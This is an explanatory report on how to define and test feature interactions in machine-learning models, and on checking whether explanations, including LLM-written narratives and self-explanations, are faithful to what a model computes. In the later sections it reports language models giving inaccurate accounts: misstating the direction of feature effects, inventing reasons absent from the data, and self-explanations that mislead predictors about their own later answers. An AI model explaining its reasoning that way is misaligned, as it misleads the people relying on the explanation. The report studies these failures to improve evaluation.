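# Testing whether explanations of feature interactions match what a model does

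## What a feature interaction is

A machine-learning model turns inputs into an output. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, debts and age and return a probability of default. A sentiment model takes the words of a film review and returns a score for how favourable the review is. Each input is a feature. Two features interact when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. The word "good" usually raises a review's score, but "not good" lowers it, so "good" doesn't contribute a fixed number of points.

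The idea of a feature interaction is older than machine learning. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, trace it to the nineteenth-century crop experiments of John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert at Rothamsted, which tested every combination of the treatments under study. Ronald Fisher later argued that only such designs give information about interactions, because varying one factor at a time cannot reveal them. Statisticians used to write interactions into a formula by hand, whereas neural networks and ensembles of decision trees learn them during training without anyone recording which ones. People often explain the finished model by giving a sensible reason why two features belong together, but that reason may not match what the model computes. Checking whether it does requires an exact definition of an interaction.

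### Effects that add and effects that do not

Most later work follows the definition in Friedman and Popescu (2008), *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*. A function F has no interaction between the features xⱼ and xₖ if it equals a sum of two parts,

F(x) = g(x without xⱼ) + h(x without xₖ),

where g ignores xⱼ and h ignores xₖ. If no such split exists, the two features interact. What a feature contributes on its own, whatever the others are, is its main effect. In the formula w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₁x₂, the first two terms are main effects and the product is an interaction.

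*Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) illustrates the difference with two tables, set side by side here. Each cell shows a model's mean prediction when x₁ and x₂ take the given values and the remaining features vary as they do in the data.

| | Additive, x₂ = 0 | Additive, x₂ = 1 | Change | Interaction, x₂ = 0 | Interaction, x₂ = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 100 | 120 | +20 | 100 | 120 | +20 |
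| x₁ = 2 | 90 | 110 | +20 | 90 | 110 | +20 |
| x₁ = 3 | 70 | 90 | +20 | 70 | 130 | +60 |

In the additive table, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 adds 20 in every row. The interaction table differs in a single cell, which is 130 instead of 90, so raising x₂ adds 60 in that row. No pair of main effects can produce this table, because a main effect of x₂ is by definition the same in every row. The effect of x₁ in the additive table is curved, since moving x₁ from 1 to 2 subtracts 10 and moving it from 2 to 3 subtracts 20, but this is not an interaction because the changes are the same for both values of x₂.

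The mixed difference puts a number on the departure from adding. It is the output with both features changed, minus the output with each changed alone, plus the output with neither changed. Take x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 as the starting point, where both tables hold 100. Changing x₁ to 3 alone gives 70, and changing x₂ to 1 alone gives 120. With both changes the additive table holds 90 and the interaction table 130:

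- additive: 90 − 70 − 120 + 100 = 0
- interaction: 130 − 70 − 120 + 100 = 40

The 40 is the difference between the two effects of x₂, 60 in the last row and 20 in the first. The zero follows from the definition. Since g does not depend on xⱼ, its value with both features changed equals its value with only xₖ changed, and its value with only xⱼ changed equals its value with neither changed. These values cancel in pairs, as do those of h.

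A mixed difference tests for an interaction only at the values compared. Changing x₁ to 2 instead of 3 gives 110 − 90 − 120 + 100 = 0 in both tables, even though one contains an interaction. A single nonzero result therefore shows that two features interact somewhere in the model, but a single zero does not rule it out.

Features can also interact without being multiplied together in the formula. In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) give the example of the ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, which returns a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose the sum is x₁ + x₂, and both features start at −1 and change to 1. The ReLU returns 0 at the start, 0 after either change alone, and 2 after both, so the mixed difference is 2.

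An interaction can involve more than two features, and the number of features is its order. Three features have a third-order interaction if F cannot be written as a sum of three functions that each ignore one of them. For example, a model might return 1 when an image has a cat's ears, nose and fur, and 0 otherwise. The ears and nose interact only when the fur is present, because their mixed difference is 1 with the fur and 0 without it.

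### Baselines and masks

For a real input, "changed" and "unchanged" usually become "present" and "absent". Most models cannot run with an input missing, so absence needs a definition. The common solution is a baseline, a value that stands in for each absent feature. Tsang and colleagues choose a neutral one that conveys an "absence of signal", such as an empty token in place of a word. Some methods instead draw the replacement values from other rows of the data and average the results. A mask records which features keep their actual values and which are replaced. With p features there are 2ᵖ possible masks, so the phrase "not very bad" has eight, including one that keeps all three words and one that keeps only "very bad". The mixed difference for "not" and "bad" compares four of these eight. The choice of replacement values and the scale of the output can each change the size of an interaction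 or make it disappear.

### Why one score per feature is not enough

Many explanation methods give each feature a single number. SHAP, one of the most widely used, is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which is calculated by adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the output changes when each is added. Suppose one model adds 10 points for each of two features, and another adds 20 points only when both are present. In the first model, each feature scores 10. In the second, the feature added first changes nothing and the one added second raises the output by 20, so each feature averages 10 over the two orders. The scores are identical, but the mixed difference is 0 in the first model and 20 in the second.

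This happens with fitted models too. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compared each feature's effect on its own with its effect alongside the other features, and labelled it as one of five types: standalone, amplified by the others, made redundant by them, switched off, or reversed. In random forests fitted to four datasets, 45–57% of the pairs of features with nearly equal SHAP values had different labels. That count includes pairs in which both features depended on the others but in different ways, so the share in which one acted alone and the other in combination must be lower. In a model of medical insurance charges, a single score for smoking merges its large effect by itself with an interaction effect that changes sign at a body-mass index of 30.

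### Three questions about the same pair

The statement "income and age interact" can mean that this model combines them, that another model trained in the same way would combine them, or that they interact in the world, for instance in the causes of default. Any of these can be true without the others.

Whether this model combines the features is a fact about one fixed function, and anyone who can run the model on chosen inputs can investigate it. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) distinguishes explaining a fixed model from explaining the learner, which means averaging over the models that the training procedure would produce.

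Training also fits noise, so the interactions in a model can differ from those in the data. Gao and Sun write that a fitted model shows some interaction on nearly every pair of features, even when the data contain none. They therefore call an interaction "real" only if the same algorithm learns it again from independent data, at a strength that matters.

Even without noise, two models that solve the same task perfectly can combine the same inputs in opposite directions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, use the quadratic formula for the roots of ax² + bx + c = 0 as an example. One model returns the root with a plus sign before the square root, and another returns the root with a minus sign. Both find a root without error. If a is 1, b goes from 4 to 5 and c goes from 0 to 4, the mixed difference of b and c is +1 for the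 plus model and −1 for the minus model.

Li and colleagues also took a network that predicts whether defendants reoffend and searched for variants with about the same accuracy by adjusting how it takes in its inputs. Across these variants, their interaction score for age and race, which measures changes in the model's error, ranged from negative to positive. The range was about 200 times narrower across networks that differed only in their random starting weights, so ordinary retraining produced much less disagreement in this experiment than equal accuracy allows.

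Interactions in the world are harder still to infer from a model. Friedman and Popescu warned that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions that the true relationship lacks, especially when features are strongly correlated. For example, suppose the true outcome is x₁² and x₂ is nearly a copy of x₁. A model that computes x₁ times x₂ predicts the outcome almost perfectly, although x₁ and x₂ don't interact in the true relationship.

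Retraining does not remove this error because every new sample contains the same near copies. Gao and Sun generated data in which only one pair of features interacted, and added noisy copies of both features, correlated at 0.9 with the originals. In 19 of 20 runs with boosted decision trees, their procedure returned the true pair and two false pairs involving copies. The false pairs did interact in the models, and independently trained models reproduced these interactions, but the function that generated the data did not contain them.

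Which question matters depends on the purpose. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) contrast a loan applicant whom a bank has turned down with a biologist looking for the genes that govern a drug response. The applicant needs to know what the bank's model did, while the biologist wants to learn about the cells and has little interest in the particular model. Their work concerns scores for single features, but it shows how easily the two aims can be confused. They trained a model to predict five-year mortality without giving it body-mass index. A scoring method that follows correlations in the data still gave body-mass index some importance, whereas a method that breaks those correlations gave it none. One of the common errors that *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists for the field is presenting a model's correlational patterns as explanations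 of real-world phenomena.

The tests below differ in which of these questions they answer. Changing a trained model's inputs or internal activity gives evidence about that model, while training again on independent data gives evidence about what the training procedure tends to learn. Establishing what happens in the world requires evidence from outside the model, such as an experiment on the system being modeled.

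### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation of an interaction may also convince people and still be wrong about the model. This report uses the distinction Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, building on earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately describes how the model arrives at its output. Because faithfulness concerns only the model, "the model multiplies x₁ by x₂" is a faithful explanation in the example of the near copies, even though the features don't interact that way in the world.

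Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who rate an explanation are rating its plausibility. They also argue against using improvements in users' performance as the test. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because the sensible-looking highlights coincide with correct outputs, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached those outputs. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning.

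They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will differ on some inputs, and it is useful to know where and by how much. For example, "Raising x₂ adds 20" is exact for two rows of the interaction table above and wrong by 40 in the remaining one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and adds that any check of an explanation must be able to refute that explanation.

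## Why the meaning of features does not show how a model combines them

The meaning of features does not show how a model combines them, but explanations of interactions often rely on it. Suppose a bank's model uses income and debt. Lenders know that both matter, and it makes sense that debt should count more against someone who earns little. Someone explaining the model might conclude that, because it predicts well, it must have learned to combine the two in this way.

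The conclusion can be false even if everything before the last step is true. A model that adds the same number of points for debt at every income also uses both features, and it may predict about as well. The premises are about lending and the quality of the predictions, so they do not determine the formula a particular trained model uses to compute its output from its inputs.

### What a column contains

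A column's name describes what someone meant to record, but a model receives only the values and can learn anything in them that helps prediction. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that hospital staff take routine samples early in the morning so that results are ready for the ward round, whereas a patient with worrying symptoms may have a test at any hour. The time a doctor orders a test therefore predicts mortality, sometimes better than the result does. Researchers first attributed a daily rise and fall of glucose in critically ill patients to the body clock, but later work traced at least part of it to more intensive sampling of the sicker patients.

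Missing test results can also carry information, because doctors often order tests when they suspect a problem. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* therefore includes control analyses that measure how much the pattern of testing contributes to the predictions. Without such a check, an interaction between a liver test and age may reflect how livers age, or the model may be combining age with the fact that a doctor was worried enough to order the test. The same caution applies to the labels that researchers give to features inside language models.

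### Which variable does the work

A model can also use a different pair of features from the one that makes sense to an expert. Oh found that when two features were near-duplicates, the fitted models relied mainly on one and left the other almost unused. The bank's data might contain both income and credit limit, which usually rise and fall together. An expert may have an excellent reason to expect income to interact with debt, while the model combines debt with credit limit and hardly uses income. For most applicants, this model would give nearly the same predictions as one that combined debt with income. The predictions would differ for someone who has just lost a well-paid job and still has a high credit limit.

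Training can also add an interaction that is not in the data, as it did in Oh's random forests. Anyone who knows the subject can probably think of a reason for the two features to interact.

### Opposite findings with equally good explanations

Two invented findings about the bank's model can both seem natural even though they show opposite interactions. In the first, heavy debt raises the predicted chance of default by 12 percentage points for low earners and by 4 for high earners, so the mixed difference is −8. This seems natural because a low earner has little left over when something goes wrong. In the second, heavy debt adds 4 points for low earners and 12 for high earners, so the mixed difference is +8. This seems natural because many low earners have to borrow, whereas a high earner who is deep in debt probably has trouble controlling spending. It would also seem natural if debt added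 8 points for everyone, because repayments fall due whatever the borrower earns.

In terms of probability, a good explanation favours the first finding over the second only if it would be easier to come by when the first is true. The odds change by the factor

P(a good explanation is available | first finding) / P(a good explanation is available | second finding).

If people can explain either finding equally well, the factor is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

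The meaning of features makes some claims hard to explain, such as the claim that failing classes helps a student pass. Interactions are usually easier to explain, because the explanation only has to account for a difference between two effects, and many background facts could make one effect larger than the other.

### What readers find convincing

Language models can now write explanations of this kind for any prediction. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a dataset, a model's prediction and a table of SHAP values. They asked it for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the model could have made that prediction. Random forests made the predictions, which were about football awards, school results and creditworthiness.

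Sixty-six lay readers found the stories convincing in 93.2% of their answers. They saw the features and the story but not the SHAP values, so they could not have noticed a mismatch between the story and the values. In a separate survey, 36 data scientists did see the SHAP values, and they found the stories convincing in 77.8% of their answers. Five of them objected that the stories relied on assumptions that might be wrong. In one published example, GPT-4 wrote that the applicant lives in "their own house", although the applicant's data list the housing as rented.

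Another survey used images that a classifier had mislabelled, such as a lighthouse labelled as a missile. The 82 respondents wrote their own explanations and then compared them with GPT-4's. In one condition, GPT-4 was told which part of the image had caused the wrong label. In the lighthouse image this was a cloud, since blurring it changed the label, and GPT-4 wrote that the cloud might resemble the trail of a launch. Respondents found these explanations at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of answers. In the other condition, GPT-4 was not given this information and wrote about the lighthouse's long shape instead. The figure for these guesses was 66.8%.

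The stories helped people understand the SHAP values. When 68 respondents had to pick the best one-sentence summary of a credit decision, 83.8% chose correctly with a story and 33.8% with a SHAP plot. But SHAP gives one number per feature, which cannot show whether the model combines two features, so any connection GPT-4 makes between features is its own addition. In a story about a failing student, for example, it wrote that the family gave no educational support despite the mother's higher education. The table listed both features but didn't show whether the model combines them.

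### Checkable statements and added assumptions

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, proposed a way to separate the two kinds of content. A second language model reads the narrative and extracts four items for each feature: its rank in importance, the direction of its effect, its value, and any assumption about why it had that effect. A program can compare the first three with the SHAP table. An example of the fourth is that fouls lowered a team's chance of an award because football fans dislike aggressive play. That reason may be true of football but have no bearing on the model. In a small test, the method flagged all 60 narratives written from scrambled tables and wrongly flagged only one of 53 correct ones.

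The assumptions were much harder to assess. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model. They reworded 47 assumptions by hand to sound unreasonable, and perplexity rose for all but five. It fell most for a claim about students' social life, and they note that one could argue social life affects grades in either direction.

They then reversed the signs and the ranking in the SHAP tables before giving them to four language models, so a table might imply that scoring goals counts against a team. Perplexity no longer separated good assumptions from bad, and for two of the four models it was lower with the false tables than with the true ones. This nearly tests the invented example above directly, because the language models had to explain the opposite of what SHAP had found, and their reasons sounded about as ordinary as before, as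 measured by perplexity.

The language models also departed from the tables by restoring the original sign for about 15–31% of the features, whereas their usual error rate would have produced only about 4%. In the student data, they did this most often for past class failures, the feature whose reversed effect is hardest to justify.

In the more recent *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) found the same tendency without altering the table. They trained random forests on data about credit, employee turnover, school results and bar exams. From each dataset they took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction, and five language models explained the prediction to each person using the three features with the largest SHAP values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct direction for 98.6% of the features, and GPT-4o mini for 71.2%. Of the direction errors,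 86% presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable prediction. The two smallest language models did this to 51–59% of the favourable features, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors plausible falsehoods and trace them to two causes. In some cases, the language model's prior associations overrode the SHAP values. One to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, reasoning that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. In other cases, the language model invented a reason because the table contained none. For a third of the students, all three features pointed towards passing, but two Mistral models presented some of them as risks, telling students who had never failed a class that their record showed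 past challenges.

Better language models make fewer of these errors, and automatic checks remove many of the rest. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) had language models revise their narratives whenever a checker found a mismatch with the SHAP table. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds cut the number of unfaithful narratives by 90%. He and Martens counted a narrative as unfaithful only if it disagreed with the table, which they assumed was right about the model. A table of single-feature scores has no entry for checking a claim about an interaction.

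### Random explanations as a control

One possible test of an explanation is whether it helps people make better decisions. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 participants explanations of two models that predict Airbnb prices and asked them to choose the one they expected to be more accurate. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The test used New York listings, so the New York model was the right choice. Each participant saw one kind of explanation: SHAP values, the coefficients of ridge or lasso regression (two forms of linear model), or, as a control, random importances. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

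| Version | Random | SHAP | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 features | 49.5 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| 27 features | 60.2 | 69.5 | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| Both together | 54.8 | 61.6 | 54.2 | 50.9 |

With 27 features, people who saw random numbers were right 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these participants chose the model with the smaller displayed error, a rule that is right in six of the ten examples with 27 features and five of the ten with 19. Without this random-number control, a reader might have credited the explanations with that success. The ridge and lasso explanations were exact, because the coefficients are the model, but overall people did no better with them than with random numbers. People did better with SHAP than with random numbers, by 9.3 percentage points with 27 features and 3.1 with 19. The experiment measured people's choices and did not ask how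 convincing they found the explanations.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two language models judge how large the error of a weekly electricity forecast was likely to be. The models were given no narrative, the narrative for that week or, as a control, a narrative written for a different week. Their confidence averaged 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 on a five-point scale, respectively, and their accuracy was 45.0%, 47.9% and 45.8%. Neither measure differed significantly between the right and the wrong narrative. Because the models stood in for human readers, the result is only indirect evidence about people.

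Studies of people support the same conclusion. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which users who saw a single explanation rated unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as genuine ones. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 320 people, who followed GPT-4o's predictions more often when a neutrally worded narrative came with them but were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Because GPT-4o made the predictions itself, the experiment is better evidence of how narratives persuade people than of how well they describe a separate model.

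### Scoring a method against human labels

Researchers can confuse plausibility with faithfulness in the same way when they evaluate a method. Archipelago, which Tsang and colleagues proposed in *How does this interaction affect me?*, has one component that detects interactions and another that gives each detected group of features a score. The score is

φ(group) = output with only the group present − output with nothing present.

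Tsang and colleagues use the review "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" as an example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "bad" and "awful" each lower the sentiment score by 3 alone and by 4 together. Archipelago's score for the pair is −4. The mixed difference is −4 + 3 + 3 + 0 = +2, because the second word adds little once the first is present. Tsang and colleagues reject the positive number as an attribution, since readers expect two negative words to have a negative score. Both numbers describe the model correctly, but only the +2 isolates the effect of combining the words. If the two effects added, Archipelago's score would be −6 and the mixed difference would be 0.

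They judge explanations by coherence, which they define as consistency with "human prior belief", because they want to keep users from concluding that a working model has failed. They measured coherence on BERT, a language model they had trained to judge film reviews, by correlating each method's most extreme scores for phrases with people's ratings of the same phrases. The correlation was 0.836 for Archipelago and −0.018 for the Shapley interaction index, which averages mixed differences. On images, they checked whether high scores went to the segments people had labelled as the object the model predicted.

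These labels record what people think of a phrase or a picture. A program that looked them up without running BERT would get a perfect correlation. If an image classifier had learned to recognise boats by the water around them, a faithful explanation method would highlight the water and score badly.

The comparison also suits Archipelago's score better than the index. The score is BERT's rating of the phrase minus its rating of an empty text, so it should agree with human ratings whenever BERT is good at its task. The index measures departures from additivity, which nobody had labelled, so its low correlation with the human ratings is not evidence that it misdescribes the model. Tsang and colleagues ran a more suitable test of their detector, on functions with planted interactions.

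The Archipelago paper had no labels for a model trained on advertising data. Its method found an interaction between the user's device and the banner's position, and the paper interpreted this to mean that the model chooses the position based on the device. But the data are for predicting clicks, and in a model that predicts clicks, the interaction would mean only that the effect of the banner's position on the prediction depends on the device.

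### What domain knowledge can do

Knowledge of the subject is still a good source of hypotheses, because an expert can name the few combinations of features worth testing. A model with 20 features has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and an analyst who tests them all will find some that stand out by chance.

A well-known case comes from psychology and concerns people rather than a trained model. Many researchers believed that mathematical and spatial ability reinforce each other in developing advanced mathematical skill. Lubinski and Humphreys (1990), in *Assessing Spurious "Moderator Effects"*, examined this idea in data on 400,000 people and showed that a curved effect of a single ability can fit better than the product of the two. This is the problem of near copies again. An analyst who fits only the product of two correlated abilities may report a synergy that is not there. Methodologists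 still disagree about whether to always fit squared terms together with the product or to include them only on strong theoretical grounds (Rdz-Navarro and Yang-Wallentin, 2020).

Domain knowledge can also expose a model that has learned something wrong. In the credit data that Van den Bulck and colleagues used, a "critical" credit history counted in the applicant's favour. A loan officer would rightly question this. The category may have a misleading name, the bank may have lent to such applicants only after closer checks, or the model may have learned an accident of the sample. Knowledge of lending suggests these possibilities, but further checks are needed to decide between them. The explanation may still be accurate, since *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a faithful explanation can accompany an incorrect prediction.

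Experts can question an odd finding only if they see it. The credit data contained three values that sound bad but counted in the applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so in 80–94% of cases. Lukassen and colleagues found a similar problem when they corrupted their electricity data so that consumption looked too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. The language models acting as judges recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when they had no narrative, and 15% when a narrative treated the corrupted figures as sensible.

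## Turning an explanation in words into a prediction that can fail

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and someone explains that "the loan was refused because income was low and debt was high together". This explanation can't be tested until it implies something definite about the scores the model would give to other applications. "Together" could mean at least two things. The model may raise the risk score only when both conditions hold, or it may add points for each and refuse because the total is too high.

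### What to settle before the test

The checklist for explainability research in *Position* (2026) includes the question of whether any experiment could refute a paper's main claim. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls for something stable to intervene on, a predictable effect of the intervention, and clear criteria for success and failure. Meeting these standards for a claim about two features involves seven choices. The table lists them for the loan example, with invented numbers.

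| To settle | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| Features | Yearly income and total debt, as the model receives them |
| Form of the combination | Both are required, and neither raises the score alone |
| Output | The risk score, before the bank turns it into a decision |
| Inputs covered | This applicant, with all other entries unchanged |
| Changes allowed | Income of 18,000 or 45,000; debt of 30,000 or 3,000 |
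| Expected size | 0 points for each alone, 2 points for both |
| Refuting result | Either alone adds 0.5 or more, or both together add less than 1.5 |

In this form, four scores can refute the claim. If the claim covered every applicant with a low income and high debt, the bank would have to repeat the comparison on a sample of them.

The word "because" makes the loan claim causal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, and what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence for one of these does not establish the next. For example, a bank might find that most refused applicants had low incomes and high debts, but this could also happen with a model that ignores income. The loan claim is about a particular case, so if the model always returns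 the same score for the same application, the bank can test the claim by editing the application and running the model again.

A claim can also be checked without an experiment. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) calls a claim about a model verifiable if a method that the intended audience accepts, such as mathematical proof, can determine whether it is accurate. If the bank's formula is short enough to read, a reader can check the claim against the formula directly, without editing any applications.

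Choosing which changes to allow takes as much care as choosing the features. If the model also receives the ratio of debt to income, an edit that changes income but not the ratio creates an application that could not exist. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied an earlier method that edits one concept at a time, and it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

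Some edits should not change the score. The loan claim is about total debt, so moving some debt from a credit card to a car loan should have no effect. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) applies the same rule to features inside language models. A feature that supposedly tracks grammar should respond to the same grammatical contrast when the words change, but a feature for one word need not.

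The analyst should choose the refuting result before seeing the scores. Suppose the scores are 0 with neither condition, 1 with each alone and 2 with both. An analyst who had not chosen a refuting result could save the claim by saying that "together" only meant that both features contributed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, argues for numerical thresholds because a claim that misses a threshold set in advance has failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly weaken it afterwards.

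### Four versions of one application

The next table shows the risk scores that four simple models would give the applicant. The bank refuses any application that scores 2 or more. The last application in the table is the original, which the bank would refuse using any of the four models, and the other three are edits of it.

| Application | Both required | Either suffices | Only debt matters | Two effects add |
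|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 0, approve | 0, approve | 0, approve | 0, approve |
| Low income, low debt | 0, approve | 2, refuse | 0, approve | 1, approve |
| High income, high debt | 0, approve | 2, refuse | 2, refuse | 1, approve |
| Low income, high debt | 2, refuse | 2, refuse | 2, refuse | 2, refuse |
| Mixed difference of the scores | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The decisions alone rule out two of the alternatives. If either condition suffices, the model also refuses the applicant with a low income and low debt. If only debt matters, it refuses the high earner with high debt. But a model that requires both conditions and a model that adds two effects make the same four decisions, so only their scores distinguish them. The scores are 0, 0, 0, 2 for the first model and 0, 1, 1, 2 for the second.

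The threshold makes the decisions interact even in the model whose score simply adds. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) uses the standard definition of a two-way classifier, which computes a score and returns 1 if the score reaches a fixed value and 0 otherwise. With refusal as 1 and approval as 0, the mixed difference of the decisions is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in both models, because low income changes the decision only when debt is high.

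The difference may not matter to the applicant, since a higher income or a lower debt would bring approval under either model, but it matters for other people. Suppose a missed payment adds 1 point in both models. A high earner with high debt and a missed payment then scores 2 in the adding model and is refused, but scores 1 in the model that requires both conditions and is approved. Someone who sees only the decisions could use this application to tell the models apart, but would already have to know what a missed payment adds.

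Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot separate. Their example is two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Here the score distinguishes the two models, as the magnet distinguishes the filings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers report which alternatives their evidence leaves open. Someone who has seen only the four decisions should therefore report that both models remain possible.

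Audits of bias in language models often mistake added effects for interactions. Many flag a combination of identities if a model treats it worse than each identity alone. The adding model in the table meets this condition, since 2 is worse than 1. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on 150 artificial datasets built from language models' real answers about people, keeping the effect of each identity but removing every interaction. With a commonly used significance test, the rule still flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 combinations in each dataset. The paper's own method, which compares each combination with the sum of the separate effects, flagged an average of 0.09.

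In the same experiment, Rahul and colleagues rounded the artificial answers to a four- or five-point questionnaire scale. About 3 of the 738 combinations in an average dataset then departed from the sum, even though no interactions had been built into the data. Using a threshold to approve or refuse is even coarser rounding, because it leaves only two categories.

Even the mixed difference of the scores does not show how a model combines two conditions, because it is −2 when either condition suffices and can also be −2 when both are required. For example, under the model that requires both, an applicant with a low income and low debt scores 0, and so does a high earner with high debt. Changing only the high earner's income to match the applicant's gives 2, and changing only the debt gives 0, so the mixed difference is 0 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −2. In Oh's experiments, interaction values alone never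 separated these two situations. Oh's labels, which also use the effect of the remaining features, identified them in 74–76% of cases. An analyst should therefore report all four scores along with the mixed difference.

### Predicting a model's answers from its explanation

A self-explanation is a language model's explanation of its own answer. Mayne and colleagues test self-explanations on the principle that a faithful one should help an observer predict how the model will answer related questions.

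In one task, a language model reads a description of a patient, answers whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model, the predictor, receives that description and answer, plus a description of a similar patient. It predicts what the first model will answer for the similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then answers for the similar patient, which shows whether the predictions were right.

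Mayne and colleagues measure the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Predictors were right about GPT-5.2 in 72.50% of cases without its explanations and in 82.05% with them. The explanations closed 34.7% of the gap to perfect accuracy (9.55 of 27.50 percentage points). The predictor sees the original answer in both conditions, so this gain excludes what the predictor could infer from the answer alone.

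The experiment covered 18 models, and five models acted as predictors. It used seven sets of questions with two possible answers, about health, income, employment, bank marketing and dilemmas for self-driving cars. Each set supplied 1,000 pairs of questions. Except for the dilemmas, the questions came from rows of existing datasets, and the two in a pair differed in at most two features. Earlier tests had mostly changed one thing at a time.

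Every model's explanations improved predictions on average. The gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The gain also varied by subject, from 6.0% on the car dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse, with a gain of −30.4%.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's pointed to a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company. All five predictors got the model's answer right when they had its own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

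Such clear cases must be uncommon, because swapping explanations usually made little difference. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The average gain per family was 30–36% with the models' own explanations and 28–33% with borrowed ones. The difference was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points and was statistically significant in all five families. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

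But predictors kept about nine-tenths of the gain when the explanation came from a different model that had no access to the first model's reasoning. Some of these explanations may be accurate because different models weigh the features in similar ways. A sensible explanation may also help just by making the original answer look well founded. When the answer to the related question was the same, predictors wrongly expected a change in 17–39% of cases without an explanation and in 12–20% with one. An explanation that makes them less likely to expect a change could therefore raise their accuracy even if its reasons were wrong.

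In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong despite having the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although the count may include cases that the predictors would also have got wrong without them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

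The gain is weaker evidence about combinations of features. Each pair of questions supplies only two of the four outputs in the loan table, and both are yes-or-no answers. An explanation can therefore score well by naming only the feature that matters most. In an income question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned neither race nor marital status, yet its prediction changed when both attributes changed. Such a pair shows that the explanation left something out, but not whether changing one attribute would have been enough or whether the model combined the two. To test an explanation of an interaction, predictions would have to cover all four versions of the question and, if possible, use the model's probabilities.

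Results also depend on who predicts and what they predict. The two strongest predictors gained about 5 percentage points from the explanations, while the other three gained 11–12, because the stronger ones already made fewer errors. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models acting as predictors can bypass the explanation. Comparing their results with and without the explanation partly guards against this. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and language models as predictors, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

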